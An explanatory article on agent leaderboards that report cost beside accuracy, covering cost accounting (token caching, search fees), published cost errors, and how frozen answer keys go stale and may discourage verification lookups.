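# Cost-aware agent leaderboards and the incentive to skip verification calls

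## How cost came to be reported beside accuracy

An agent leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI agents by how well they do on a set of test tasks. Most early leaderboards showed only accuracy. Since 2024, a growing number have also shown what each agent cost to run, and several plot accuracy against cost so that buyers can see how much accuracy they get for their money.

### Agents, lookups and answer keys

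An *agent* here is a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as a search engine, a browser or a database. Its *scaffold* is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes agents from other language-model software by degree: a system is more of an agent the more complex its environment, the less supervision it needs, and the more the model controls what happens next.

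Suppose someone asks an agent when the city museum closes on Thursday. The model's training text included the museum's website, so it would answer 5 p.m. without using any tool. That is its *stored answer*, which could also come from a note saved from an earlier conversation or an old cached copy of the page. If the agent opens the museum's live website, it makes a *lookup*, a tool call that fetches current information from outside the agent. If it has already settled on 5 p.m. and opens the website to make sure, the lookup is also a *verification call*, a tool call that checks an answer or assumption the agent already holds. Some verification calls fetch nothing, such as when a coding agent runs its program against a few tests. The agent's *trace* is the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and results.

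A benchmark (a set of tasks with a method of grading) often grades replies against an *answer key*, a list of reference or "gold" answers. The key is *frozen* if nobody updates it after release. If the key lists 5 p.m. for the museum, an agent that replies 5 p.m. gets the point, whether or not it looked the time up. The lookup still costs money, mostly because the model has to read the fetched page and model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

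### The cost-accuracy frontier

Four invented agents answer the same 100 questions:

| Agent | Cost of 100 questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | $2 | 50% |
| Birch | $6 | 56% |
| Cedar | $10 | 70% |
| Dogwood | $18 | 68% |

Cedar *dominates* Dogwood, meaning that it is both cheaper and more accurate, so there is no reason to pick Dogwood on cost or accuracy. No agent dominates Ash, Birch or Cedar. Ash is the cheapest, Cedar is the most accurate, and Birch is more accurate than Ash and cheaper than Cedar. These three agents form the *cost-accuracy frontier*, also known as the Pareto frontier, which is the set of agents that no other agent dominates.

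Birch passes that test and fails a stricter one. A user could toss a coin for each question and send it to Ash on heads and to Cedar on tails. Over many questions the cost would settle halfway between the two agents, at $6 per hundred, and so would the accuracy, at 60%. The coin-tosser pays what Birch costs and gets four more questions in a hundred right. With a weighted coin that picks Ash with probability *p*, the results are:

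cost = *p* × $2 + (1 − *p*) × $10

accuracy = *p* × 50% + (1 − *p*) × 70%

As *p* falls from 1 to 0, both quantities change linearly from Ash's values to Cedar's, so the mixtures form a straight line between the two agents on the chart. Birch lies below that line. Many cost-aware leaderboards mark all the undominated agents, but the Princeton researchers who did most to establish the practice apply a stricter test. They connect agents with straight segments so that every other agent lies underneath.

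Their later charts start the chain at the origin, the point with no cost and no accuracy, because a user can always choose not to run an agent. This can keep the cheapest agent in the table off the frontier. An agent that cost $1 per hundred questions and got 10% of them right, for example, would fall below the line, because running Ash on half the questions and leaving the rest blank also costs $1 and gets 25% right. The first agent on the chain after the origin is therefore always the one with the most correct answers per dollar, which here is Ash, an agent that gets half its questions wrong.

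### The HumanEval study

The argument for reporting cost began with the fact that developers can climb an accuracy-only leaderboard by paying for more model calls. Language models give somewhat different output each time, so calling a model repeatedly can raise the score if there is some way to pick out a good attempt. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a competitive programming system whose accuracy rose from near zero on a single try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

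To find out how much this mattered, Kapoor and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which several elaborate agents had reported record scores. They reran three of those agents. LDB debugs the model's code as it executes, LATS searches through many alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model critique a failed attempt before trying again. They compared these agents with three simple baselines. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times until its program passes the problem's example tests. "Warming" does the same but raises the randomness of the output over successive attempts. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The figures below are averages over five runs, at April 2024 prices.

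| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, single attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best of the elaborate agents, while LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. GPT-4 on its own is in the same position as Birch. No single agent in the table dominates it, but a mixture of escalation and warming would solve about 91% of the problems at the same cost of $1.93.

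The study did not settle whether planning and self-critique are generally worth their cost. HumanEval problems are short, and the researchers acknowledged that these techniques might be worth the expense on harder programming tasks. They claimed that accuracy alone could not show this, so even a scientist who doesn't care about expense has reason to control for cost.

All three cheap baselines check their work by running each program against the example tests and trying again only if it fails, so the result does not show that agents do better by checking less. Running the tests added nothing to the reported cost, which covered only calls to the language model. The comparison showed how expensive the other agents' deliberation was. A web lookup does add to the cost, because the model has to read whatever comes back.

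Kapoor and colleagues also addressed the objection that dollar costs are too unstable to serve as a scientific measurement, because prices fall and large providers can undercut small ones. They replied that researchers comparing training methods can control for computing power instead, while developers choosing an agent for a product want its actual, current price. For developers, they recommended publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

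Once cost is reported, developers can also optimize for it. The same researchers did this on HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require evidence from more than one Wikipedia article. They used a program to search for agent settings that kept accuracy high and the prompt short, mainly by including fewer worked examples. Compared with the default settings of the toolkit they used, the running cost fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. Accuracy in that test meant retrieving all the right articles, so the search had nothing to gain by dropping retrieval. When a benchmark grades only the final answer, the same kind of search is not directly penalized for dropping it.

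### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The HumanEval study covered one benchmark and a handful of agents. Much of the same team then built a leaderboard to make the comparison routine. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. The team chose them from 30 candidates, according to the paper's conference version (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026). HAL's software takes any agent that meets a simple interface, runs it on isolated machines, logs every call to a model, grades the output against the benchmark's gold answers, and totals the cost.

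Higher spending seldom put an agent on the frontier. The most expensive model run was on it for only 1 of the 9 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, at $15 per million input tokens, appeared there on one of the eight benchmarks it was run on. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 per million, appeared on seven of nine. Part of Gemini 2.0 Flash's success comes from how the frontier is drawn. Because it starts at the origin, it always includes the agent with the most correct answers per dollar.

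The scaffold mattered too. On Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on websites, one scaffold running GPT-5 cost $171, while another running Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, about nine times as much. The live site of Princeton University's *HAL* lists the cheaper agent as slightly more accurate, at 42.3% against 40.0%. The HAL team could afford only a single run for most of its evaluations, so the difference in accuracy may be noise, but noise cannot explain the $1,400 difference in cost.

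HAL's results also suggest that not all spending is wasteful, since accuracy rose with the number of tokens used on 6 of the 9 benchmarks. But setting a model to reason for longer left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons. The best performers also differed depending on whether usage was measured in dollars or tokens. Kapoor and colleagues found Opus 4.1 on the frontier three times out of eight when they used tokens instead of dollars, and they note that the price of o3 had dropped by 80% since its release. Price changes can therefore move an agent onto or off the dollar frontier even if its behavior stays the same.

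The team read a sample of the traces too, and found shortcuts that neither accuracy nor cost would reveal.

### Leaderboards that show cost in late 2026

HAL's site still lists accuracy and dollar cost side by side, now for 26,597 runs. Princeton University has paused adding new models while the team works on measuring reliability. Other leaderboards have adopted the format. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* plots an overall score against cost per task. Version 2.1 of the index, from November 2026, covers 322 tasks with three attempts at each and calculates cost from token prices, adjusted for text the provider has cached, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The public leaderboard for CursorBench, a test suite drawn from real sessions in the Cursor code editor, lists average cost, tokens and number of steps beside each correctness score, as Epoch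 AI notes. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which tests agents in unfamiliar interactive environments, also plots score against cost per task and excludes any system that cost $10,000 or more to run.

*The Open Agent Leaderboard*, launched in 2026, compares whole agent systems across six benchmarks. In the top five published by its organisers, the average cost per task ranged from $0.66 to $8.54, and the top three all used the same model in different scaffolds. Failed runs cost 20 to 54% more than successful ones, so an agent that gives up early can look cheaper to run.

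Not all leaderboards report cost beside accuracy. The front page of SWE-bench, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, reports the percentage of tasks each entry solved.

Among current leaderboards, Vals AI's *Finance Agent* (2026) is the most informative about lookups. It gives agents a web search tool and access to US company filings, then asks them questions a junior analyst might get, each written to have a single correct answer. In the October 2026 edition, since replaced by a slightly newer one, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.59% at $9.03 per question and GLM 5.3 Flash scored 57.85% at 10 cents. A reader with a budget will favor the cheaper model. The top performers made relatively many tool calls, but this doesn't show that they looked more things up, because most of the leading models used the calculator more than any other tool, working through the numbers once they had found the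 right filing. Weaker models relied more on web search and on querying the pages they had fetched, and those extra calls did not lead them to correct answers.

Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* scores models without an answer key, on tasks that users bring to the site. In October 2026, its frontier ran from GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, at $0.01 per task, to Claude Opus 5.5, at $6.17. Readers can redraw the frontier for short, typical or long tasks. Users ask about the world as it is that day, so an out-of-date answer can disappoint them.

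Most of the other tables grade against prewritten references or tests. In HAL's results for SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, for example, a tool-calling agent running on o3 solves 9.2% of the problems for $111.11. A "zero-shot" agent, which just gives the problem to the smaller o4-mini, also solves 9.2%, for $1.74. The pair is weak evidence about tools, because the models differ and both agents fail on over 90% of the problems. But the chart shows the two agents at the same accuracy, with one costing 64 times as much as the other.

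The museum question would give the same result. An agent that answers 5 p.m. without checking and an agent that opens the website first both earn the point, but the second also pays for the page. If the museum now closes at 6 p.m. and the answer key still lists 5 p.m., the agent that checked pays for the page and loses the point. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues criticised WebArena, a benchmark built on copies of websites, because its sites don't change as real ones do, but they treated that problem separately from cost. Together, the two problems raise the question of what a chart of accuracy against cost rewards when checking costs money and the answer key does not change.

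## What the cost figure counts: tokens, search fees and cached text

An agent that opens the museum's website costs more to run than one that answers from memory, but how much more depends on what the leaderboard counts as cost. During a long run, most of the text a model reads is text it has already read. Researchers disagree about how much to charge for this repeated text and whether to include search companies' fees.

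### The bill for one run

A language model does not remember earlier calls, so at each step the scaffold sends it the whole run so far: the instructions, the question, what the model has already written and the tool results. The provider charges for this *input* and charges several times more per token for the *output* the model writes. If the first search in a run returns 800 tokens and the agent then makes 19 more searches before answering, the model reads those 800 tokens 20 times.

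Providers reduce the charge for repeated text with a *prompt cache*. They keep their processing of text the model has already read and bill it at a lower rate when the next call begins with the same text. A prompt cache does not replace a lookup, because the agent still has to fetch the page once. (Some agents also reuse old tool results instead of fetching new ones, which does avoid the lookup.)

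Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, write the token part of the bill as a formula. *I* is the total number of input tokens, *R* the number read from the cache, *W* the number written to it, and *O* the number of output tokens:

token cost = (*I* − *R* − *W*) × input price + *R* × cache-read price + *W* × cache-write price + *O* × output price

Search engines and page-fetching services charge by the call. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, add these fees to get what they call a unified cost:

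unified cost = token cost + (searches × price per search) + (page fetches × price per fetch)

They set both prices at a flat $0.001 per call, an average based on their own experiments.

The search fee is often the smaller part of what a lookup costs. Liu and colleagues ran a basic search agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching. When they raised the limit on each tool from 10 calls to 100, the agent's average number of calls per question rose from 8.5 to 15.6 and its cost per question from 5.2 to 9.9 cents. Fees for the seven extra calls made up only 0.7 cents of the increase. The other 4 cents paid for tokens, as the model read more results and took more steps.

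The scaffold largely determines how many tokens a lookup adds. *Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs. In its version of the basic search agent, each search also fetches all ten pages it finds and gives the model up to 10,000 characters of each. The paper's own system, SLIM, returns only titles, addresses and short snippets, and the model then chooses which pages to open. Twenty searches therefore take 20 paid operations in SLIM and up to 220 in the basic agent. At the paper's prices of $0.50 per thousand searches and $0.83 per thousand page fetches, the fees are 1 cent for SLIM and up to nearly 18 cents for the basic agent.

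### One run under four accounting rules

Two more invented agents, Elm and Fir, answer the same question. Elm makes 20 searches and writes 200 tokens at each step. Fir makes 2 searches and writes 4,400 tokens at each step, because it reasons at length. Both start with 2,000 tokens of instructions, and each search returns 800 tokens.

Elm calls the model 21 times, once for each search and once for the answer. The input grows by 1,000 tokens per call, from 2,000 at the first to 22,000 at the last, and adds up to 252,000 tokens, of which 22,000 are new and 230,000 are repeated. Fir makes three calls, with 12,400 tokens of new input and 9,200 of repeated input.

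| | Elm | Fir |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 20 | 2 |
| New input tokens | 22,000 | 12,400 |
| Repeated input tokens | 230,000 | 9,200 |
| Output tokens | 4,200 | 13,200 |

Suppose the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, the prices Yen and colleagues list for OpenAI's o3, and that cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price. The next table shows the bill under four rules. The last column shows how much one more search, made at the end of the run to check the answer, would add to Elm's bill.

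| Accounting rule | Elm | Fir | Elm's extra check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All input at full price, no search fees | 53.8¢ | 14.9¢ | 4.8¢ |
| Repeated input at the cache price, no search fees | 12.4¢ | 13.2¢ | 0.8¢ |
| Repeated input at the cache price, $1 per thousand searches | 14.4¢ | 13.4¢ | 0.9¢ |
| Repeated input free, $0.50 per thousand searches | 8.8¢ | 13.1¢ | 0.4¢ |

Which agent is cheaper changes with each row. Fir's bill barely changes because most of it is for output, which every rule charges the same way. Elm's varies by a factor of six. The price of the extra check varies even more, from 0.4 to 4.8 cents, because by the end of the run each new call makes the model reread 22,000 old tokens.

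The search fee can reverse the order only because the two bills are already close. With repeated input charged at the cache price, Elm and Fir cost the same when a thousand searches cost about 48 cents, and Fir is cheaper at any higher fee. The treatment of repeated input matters much more in this example. Charging full price for it makes Elm look more than three times as expensive as Fir, and leaving it out makes Elm look a third cheaper.

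Published studies use several of these rules. Liu and colleagues charge for cached tokens at the provider's reduced rate and add the flat fee for each call, as in the third row. Yen and colleagues leave cached tokens out and charge $0.50 per thousand searches, as in the fourth. They argue that practical systems for long searches will cache most of their input. That is a good reason to use the cache price, but it doesn't justify a price of zero. Elm's repeated input costs 4.6 cents at the cache price, slightly more than its new input.

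Liu and colleagues' figures show how much the cache discount matters. Their full system, BATS, normally deletes old tool results from the model's input. When they kept the results, cached tokens per question rose from 393,000 to 918,000, but the total cost rose only from about $1.10 to $1.20. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 24.6% with deletion and 24.3% without.

### When search fees change the ranking

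*Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports token costs and tool fees separately. It also leaves out cached tokens and uses the same search and page-fetching prices as Yen and colleagues. For an agent running on the inexpensive model GLM-4.7-Flash, tokens cost 0.86 cents per BrowseComp question and search and page fetches cost 3.90 cents, so fees made up 82% of the total. With Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, whose tokens cost several times more, fees made up 44% and 48% respectively.

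Including the fees can change which agent looks cheapest. ResearchRubrics asks agents to write research reports and grades them against detailed criteria. Lee and colleagues report these averages for a single run:

| Model | Tool calls | Token cost | Tool fees | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33.1 | 0.70¢ | 2.22¢ | 2.92¢ | 37.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.9 | 1.51¢ | 1.25¢ | 2.76¢ | 40.0 |
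| Qwen3.5-122B | 14.1 | 1.82¢ | 0.93¢ | 2.75¢ | 40.5 |

On token cost alone, all three agents are undominated, and GLM-4.7-Flash is the cheapest by more than half. With tool fees included, it is the most expensive and has the lowest score. Adding the fees moves GLM-4.7-Flash from cheapest to most expensive on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, but it stays cheapest on BrowseComp, where all three agents search heavily.

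A leaderboard that counts only tokens favors agents that use a cheap model and search a lot. Including search fees reduces that advantage. As models get cheaper, these fees will make up a larger share of the bill unless search prices fall just as fast, so developers will save proportionally more by cutting searches.

Some benchmarks have no search fee. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, which the agent searches on the researchers' own machines. Lee and colleagues set the tool cost for this benchmark to zero. Their GLM-4.7-Flash agent made 25 calls per question and used 0.67 cents of tokens. At the web prices they use elsewhere, those calls would have added about 1.3 cents, tripling the total. Setting the tool cost to zero also leaves out the cost of running the 8-billion-parameter model that searches the collection. The agent still pays for the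 tokens it reads in the results, so making fewer searches saves some money, but much less than it would on the open web.

### Errors in published costs

Leaderboard operators can misapply even a clear rule. Kapoor and colleagues priced HAL's model calls by the token, at the prices in force on September 24, 2025, and let users update those prices in the software. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated the costs using 58,197 records from HAL's public logs, each covering one agent's attempt at one task. They applied the formula above with a single price list, left out fees for external tools, and compared the results with HAL's published costs for 333 runs, each of which is one agent's pass through a whole benchmark.

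The median ratio of published to rebuilt cost was 1.00, so the two figures agreed in the typical run. The ratio was 5 at the 95th percentile and was highest, at 11.7, in a run that HAL listed at $489.29 but whose tokens cost $41.76.

Srinivasan and Menzies trace the largest gaps to the prompt cache. Judging by the logged totals, the software seems to have counted cached tokens twice in two runs of agents using Anthropic's models. HAL listed the second run at $1,789.67, but its rebuilt cost was $180.13. The same agent had run about five hours earlier with similar token use and a substantially different published cost. For Elm, counting the 230,000 repeated tokens twice at full price would raise the bill from 12 cents to a dollar. Such errors most affect agents that take many steps, because they have the most repeated text.

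Another group of gaps comes from old prices. For 16 runs with o3, HAL calculated costs at $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while Srinivasan and Menzies used the later prices of $2 and $8, a fivefold difference. HAL applied the old prices to some runs even after the change.

The median of 1.00 is consistent with a leaderboard that counts only token charges. It does not settle whether HAL adds search fees, because many of its benchmarks test programming and involve little or no paid search. The rebuilt costs are also imperfect, because the logs had no usable token records for 42 runs and the researchers had to make assumptions about cache prices for some others.

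Costs also depend on which tasks an evaluator runs. On HAL's 50-task version of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, the hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt, compared with $2.59 for medium-difficulty tasks. Evaluators sometimes run only the medium-difficulty tasks because they are the most efficient at separating good agents from bad ones. Srinivasan and Menzies found that this would understate the cost of the full benchmark by about 20%.

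### How much accuracy the extra money buys

Srinivasan and Menzies also tested whether paying more buys a real improvement in accuracy. On each of seven benchmarks, they ranked the undominated agents by cost and compared each one with the next most expensive. In 27 of the 35 comparisons, the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

Their test looks only at tasks where one agent succeeds and the other fails, since the rest do not help tell the two apart. If the agents are equally good, each such task is like a coin toss. When all *m* of these tasks favor the same agent, the probability of a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, is

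*p* = 2 × (1/2)^*m*

Five tasks give *p* = 0.06 and six give *p* = 0.03, so an agent needs at least six to pass the usual threshold of 0.05. On a benchmark with *n* tasks, the smallest gap the test can detect is 6/*n*. The researchers had complete results for 48 of the SWE-bench tasks, so the smallest detectable gap was 12.5 percentage points. AssistantBench, which tests agents on everyday web tasks, had 33 usable tasks, so its smallest detectable gap was 18.2 points, which is larger than the gap between its best and worst agents. USACO, a set of 307 competitive programming problems, was the only benchmark on which every step passed.

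Real comparisons are harder because each agent usually solves some tasks that the other misses, and because testing many pairs requires a stricter threshold. The most accurate SWE-bench run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The cheaper agent may still be worse, and a real gap of 14.6 points would matter a great deal to a buyer. The researchers estimate that a true gap would have to be 20.7 points for a test on these tasks to detect it 80% of the time, even without the stricter threshold.

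Small benchmarks put verification at a disadvantage. Suppose an agent makes a verification call on every task, and this corrects 5 answers in 100. On 48 tasks it would correct two or three, too few to distinguish from chance, but the calls would add to the cost of every task.

### Price and benefit

Of the four rules in the worked example, lookups look most expensive under the one that charges full price for repeated input and cheapest under the one that leaves it out, even though that rule adds a small search fee. The rule Lee and colleagues use for BrowseComp-Plus leaves out that fee too, so lookups look cheaper still. For someone choosing an agent, the most accurate figure includes cached text at the provider's actual rate and the fee for every search and page fetch. Publishing the number of tool calls beside the token counts would let readers apply their own search prices.

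Even an exact cost figure does not measure how useful a lookup was. Using GLM-4.7-Flash on BrowseComp, Yen and colleagues found that SLIM made 52 tool calls per question, cost 4.9 cents and got 17.3% of the questions right. A rival system, Search-o1, made 155 calls, cost 15.9 cents and got 7.7% right. Search-o1 fetched a lot of text that did not help it.

The same check can also improve accuracy more on one benchmark than on another. In BATS, the model reviews each proposed answer against the conditions in the question before accepting it. Liu and colleagues removed this step from a version of the system that stops at the first answer to pass the review. Accuracy fell from 18.7% to 15.4% on BrowseComp, but only from 23.0% to 22.0% on a set of 200 search questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The researchers attribute the smaller drop to the exam questions being shorter,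 which gives the model fewer details to check.

In the museum example, opening the website costs the same whether or not the closing time has changed. The benefit of checking depends on how often the time changes and how much trouble a wrong answer causes, and the cost figure includes neither. That benefit can show up only in the leaderboard's accuracy score, and only if the answer key is up to date.

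## Answer keys that stay fixed while facts change

The people who write an answer key check its answers once. Leaderboards then use the key for years, and some of the answers go out of date. To avoid this, benchmark designers favor questions whose answers cannot change. That keeps the key correct but leaves few questions that an agent could get wrong by trusting old information.

### How a key is made and reused

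*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) describes how annotators wrote an answer key for 466 questions that call for web browsing, file reading and other tools. An annotator started from a source that should last, such as a Wikipedia article, wrote a question with one short answer, and recorded the answer. Two more annotators then answered the question independently. About 68% of the questions passed this check as written, and the team repaired or removed the rest. Each question took about two hours of annotators' time. A program grades an agent by comparing its final reply with the recorded answer, allowing only for differences in format.

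Agreement among three annotators is good evidence that a question is clear and its answer correct. It doesn't show that the answer will stay correct, because all three look at the same web at about the same time. An undated question refers to the day it is asked, so its correct answer can change after the key is written. Designers therefore often write a date into the question, as in a GAIA question about astronauts' time in space as of August 2023.

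An answer key can stay in use for years after it is written. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *When Benchmarks Age* that two question sets, Natural Questions from 2019 and TruthfulQA from 2022, each received more than 1,000 citations in 2024. They also point out that the answer key for SelfAware, a set released in 2023, lists China as the world's most populous country, although India now has more people.

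Other old answer keys also contain outdated answers. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared reference answers in popular question sets with the correct answers in 2025. The number of teams in the Greek Super League had changed from 18 to 14, and the host of the next Winter Olympics had changed from Beijing to Milan. The Milan answer also became outdated when those games took place in February 2026.

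### Four outcomes when a fact changes

When the museum's closing time moves from 5 p.m. to 6 p.m., an agent may give either time and the key may list either.

| | Key lists 5 p.m. (old) | Key lists 6 p.m. (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent replies 5 p.m. | Stale answer earns the point | Stale answer loses the point |
| Agent replies 6 p.m. | Current answer loses the point | Current answer earns the point |

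With a new key, the score is right in both cases. With an old key, it is wrong in both.

A key can catch stale answers if it was written after a fact changed and the model's training ended before the change. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) reports such answers on a set of 214 time-consuming web tasks, where 15% of the errors examined from language models without web access were outdated answers. The key catches fewer stale answers as developers train newer models on newer text, because those models have already learned the answer in the key.

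If the museum changes its hours after the key is finished, the old-key column applies. A model trained after the change may answer 6 p.m. from memory and lose the point. An older model earns the point if it answers 5 p.m. from memory, but loses it if a lookup corrects the answer to 6 p.m.

### How far five question sets had aged by July 2025

Jiang and colleagues measured how common these cases are in TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware, which came out between 2017 and 2023. All five are question-answering sets for language models, not agent benchmarks.

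A language model first picked out the *time-sensitive* questions, those with a factual answer that can change. On July 18 and 19, 2025, a search program looked for the current answer to each one, first on Wikipedia and then, if necessary, on the wider web. Seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions without tools. A language model judged whether each pair of answers stated the same fact.

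For each of the *n* time-sensitive questions in a set, let *k* be the key's answer, *c* the current answer and *m* the model's answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The three measures are:

Dataset Drift Score = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*k* ≠ *c*]

Evaluation Misleading Rate = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*m* = *c* and *m* ≠ *k*]

Temporal Alignment Gap = (1/*n*) Σ (1[*m* = *c*] − 1[*m* = *k*])

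The drift score is the share of time-sensitive questions with an outdated key. The misleading rate is the share on which the model gives the current answer and is marked wrong. The alignment gap is positive if the model's answers match current facts more often than they match the key.

Questions on which the model matches both answers, or neither, add nothing to the gap. The gap is therefore the share of questions on which a current answer is marked wrong minus the share on which an old answer is marked right. Jiang and colleagues do not report the second share separately, so the last column below calculates it as the misleading rate minus the gap. The last three columns are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only.

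| Question set | Questions | Time-sensitive | Outdated key | GPT-4o-mini: current answer, no point | GPT-4o-mini: old answer, point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 19.9% | 12.4% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 17.1% | 12.7% |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 24.1% | 11.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 23.1% | 7.5% |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 22.1% | 7.2% |

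The published drift scores run from 24% to 64%. Misleading rates ranged from 7.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ to 24.1% for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. The alignment gap was positive in 70% of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

These percentages are much smaller as shares of the whole question set. Outdated answers make up 0.8% of all TriviaQA questions and 7.2% of all TruthfulQA questions. GPT-4o-mini's 24.1% on Natural Questions is about 2.5% of that full set.

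The two ends of the published drift range, 64% for BoolQ and 24% for Natural Questions, may also be wrong. Both match, to two decimal places, the paper's figures for how often Qwen2.5-14B gave the current answer on those sets. They also conflict with GPT-4o-mini's results. On BoolQ, its reply matched both the key and the current answer for 60.7% of the time-sensitive questions, so at most 39% of the keys can be outdated. For another 30%, its reply matched only one of the two, so those keys must be outdated. The true BoolQ figure should therefore lie between about 30% and 39%. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 35% for Natural Questions. These bounds could be off by a few points, because the judging model was about 97% accurate, but they suggest that the five sets had aged to a more similar degree than the published range implies.

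The search for current answers also introduced errors. Human reviewers checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.5% of them accurate. A wrong retrieved answer will usually differ from the key and make a correct key look outdated, so these errors could account for up to about ten percentage points of drift. The program may also have missed some changes, which would make drift look smaller, because its instructions allowed it to use evidence that was not the most recent.

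The eight models had no tools, so the misleading rates describe answers given from memory. An agent that always found the current answer would lose the point on every question with an outdated key, so its misleading rate would equal the drift score. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DR-Arena* that fixed benchmarks with outdated keys penalize research agents for finding fresh evidence. They do not measure how often this happens, and the figures from question-answering sets cannot be used to estimate it, because agent benchmarks contain different kinds of questions.

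### Questions chosen because their answers do not change

Many designers try to write questions whose answers won't go out of date. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), requires reference answers that do not change over time. Mialon and colleagues gave GAIA's annotators the same requirement. Yoran and colleagues removed tasks whose answers would probably change soon and added dates to others.

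In *DeepSearchQA*, Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied the policy to a whole agent benchmark. Each of their 900 prompts either includes a date or refers to a source that does not change. One prompt requires a list of countries with between 1 and 2 million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The researchers call this design the "Static Web Assumption". They consider it necessary for reproducibility but acknowledge that it limits testing on breaking news. They also warn that answers can become outdated if websites remove or substantially alter the source pages, so the key needs periodic manual review.

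For the museum, a question of this kind would be "When did the museum close on Thursdays in June 2024?" The answer will always be 5 p.m. In 2026, an agent that learned the time in 2024 can answer correctly from memory, while one that opens the live website finds 6 p.m. and has to look for an archived copy.

An agent still has to look up data in a benchmark like this, because few models will have memorized which countries meet all three World Bank conditions. The benchmark can therefore measure whether an agent finds facts its model hasn't memorized, but it has no questions that test whether the agent notices when a memorized fact has changed.

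People really ask the kinds of questions that are excluded. One participant in the AssistantBench study wanted to know whether any tickets under $100 were left for Billy Joel's concerts that year, excluding seats with a restricted view. Yoran and colleagues left this task out because they could not grade it automatically. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding live questions, such as one about the current members of a UK parliamentary committee.

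Pletenev and colleagues collected factual questions that users had asked an AI chat assistant, and most had answers that could change. To balance their training data, they had to generate 1,449 more questions with permanent answers. In the five sets that Jiang and colleagues examined, only 2 to 20% of questions were time-sensitive. The comparison is rough because Pletenev and colleagues were studying changeable questions and their sample may not represent ordinary use.

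Pletenev and colleagues recommend using their classifier to remove from test sets any questions whose answers can change, for fairness. This is reasonable when a model has no tools, since it has no information about events after its training. The argument is much weaker for an agent with a search engine, whose job includes looking up current facts.

### Audits of agent benchmarks

AssistantBench, one of HAL's benchmarks, has many tasks whose answers could have changed since its release in July 2024. Yoran and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long their answers should last. For 43.5% of them, a date constraint meant the answer would never change, and for another 15.4% it was very unlikely to change for several years. For the remaining 41.1%, or about 88 tasks, the answer was unlikely to change within a year, which has long since passed, but could change later. These tasks include questions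 about business details, such as the timetable of a fitness class.

The classification shows only how many answers could have changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to checking how many did. It reviews 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures, including 23 from AssistantBench. Across the five benchmarks, 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had succeeded but the grading program missed it, and in 7 the task was broken.

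Five of the seven broken tasks came from AssistantBench. Dong and colleagues attribute them to changes in the web environment, such as search engines that no longer worked and CAPTCHAs that blocked the agent. In one run, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google. The agents on these five tasks failed because they could not reach the information, not because the answer key was outdated.

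An outdated answer key can mark current answers wrong and stale answers right. Dong and colleagues sampled only answers recorded as failures, so their audit could have found the first kind of error but not the second.

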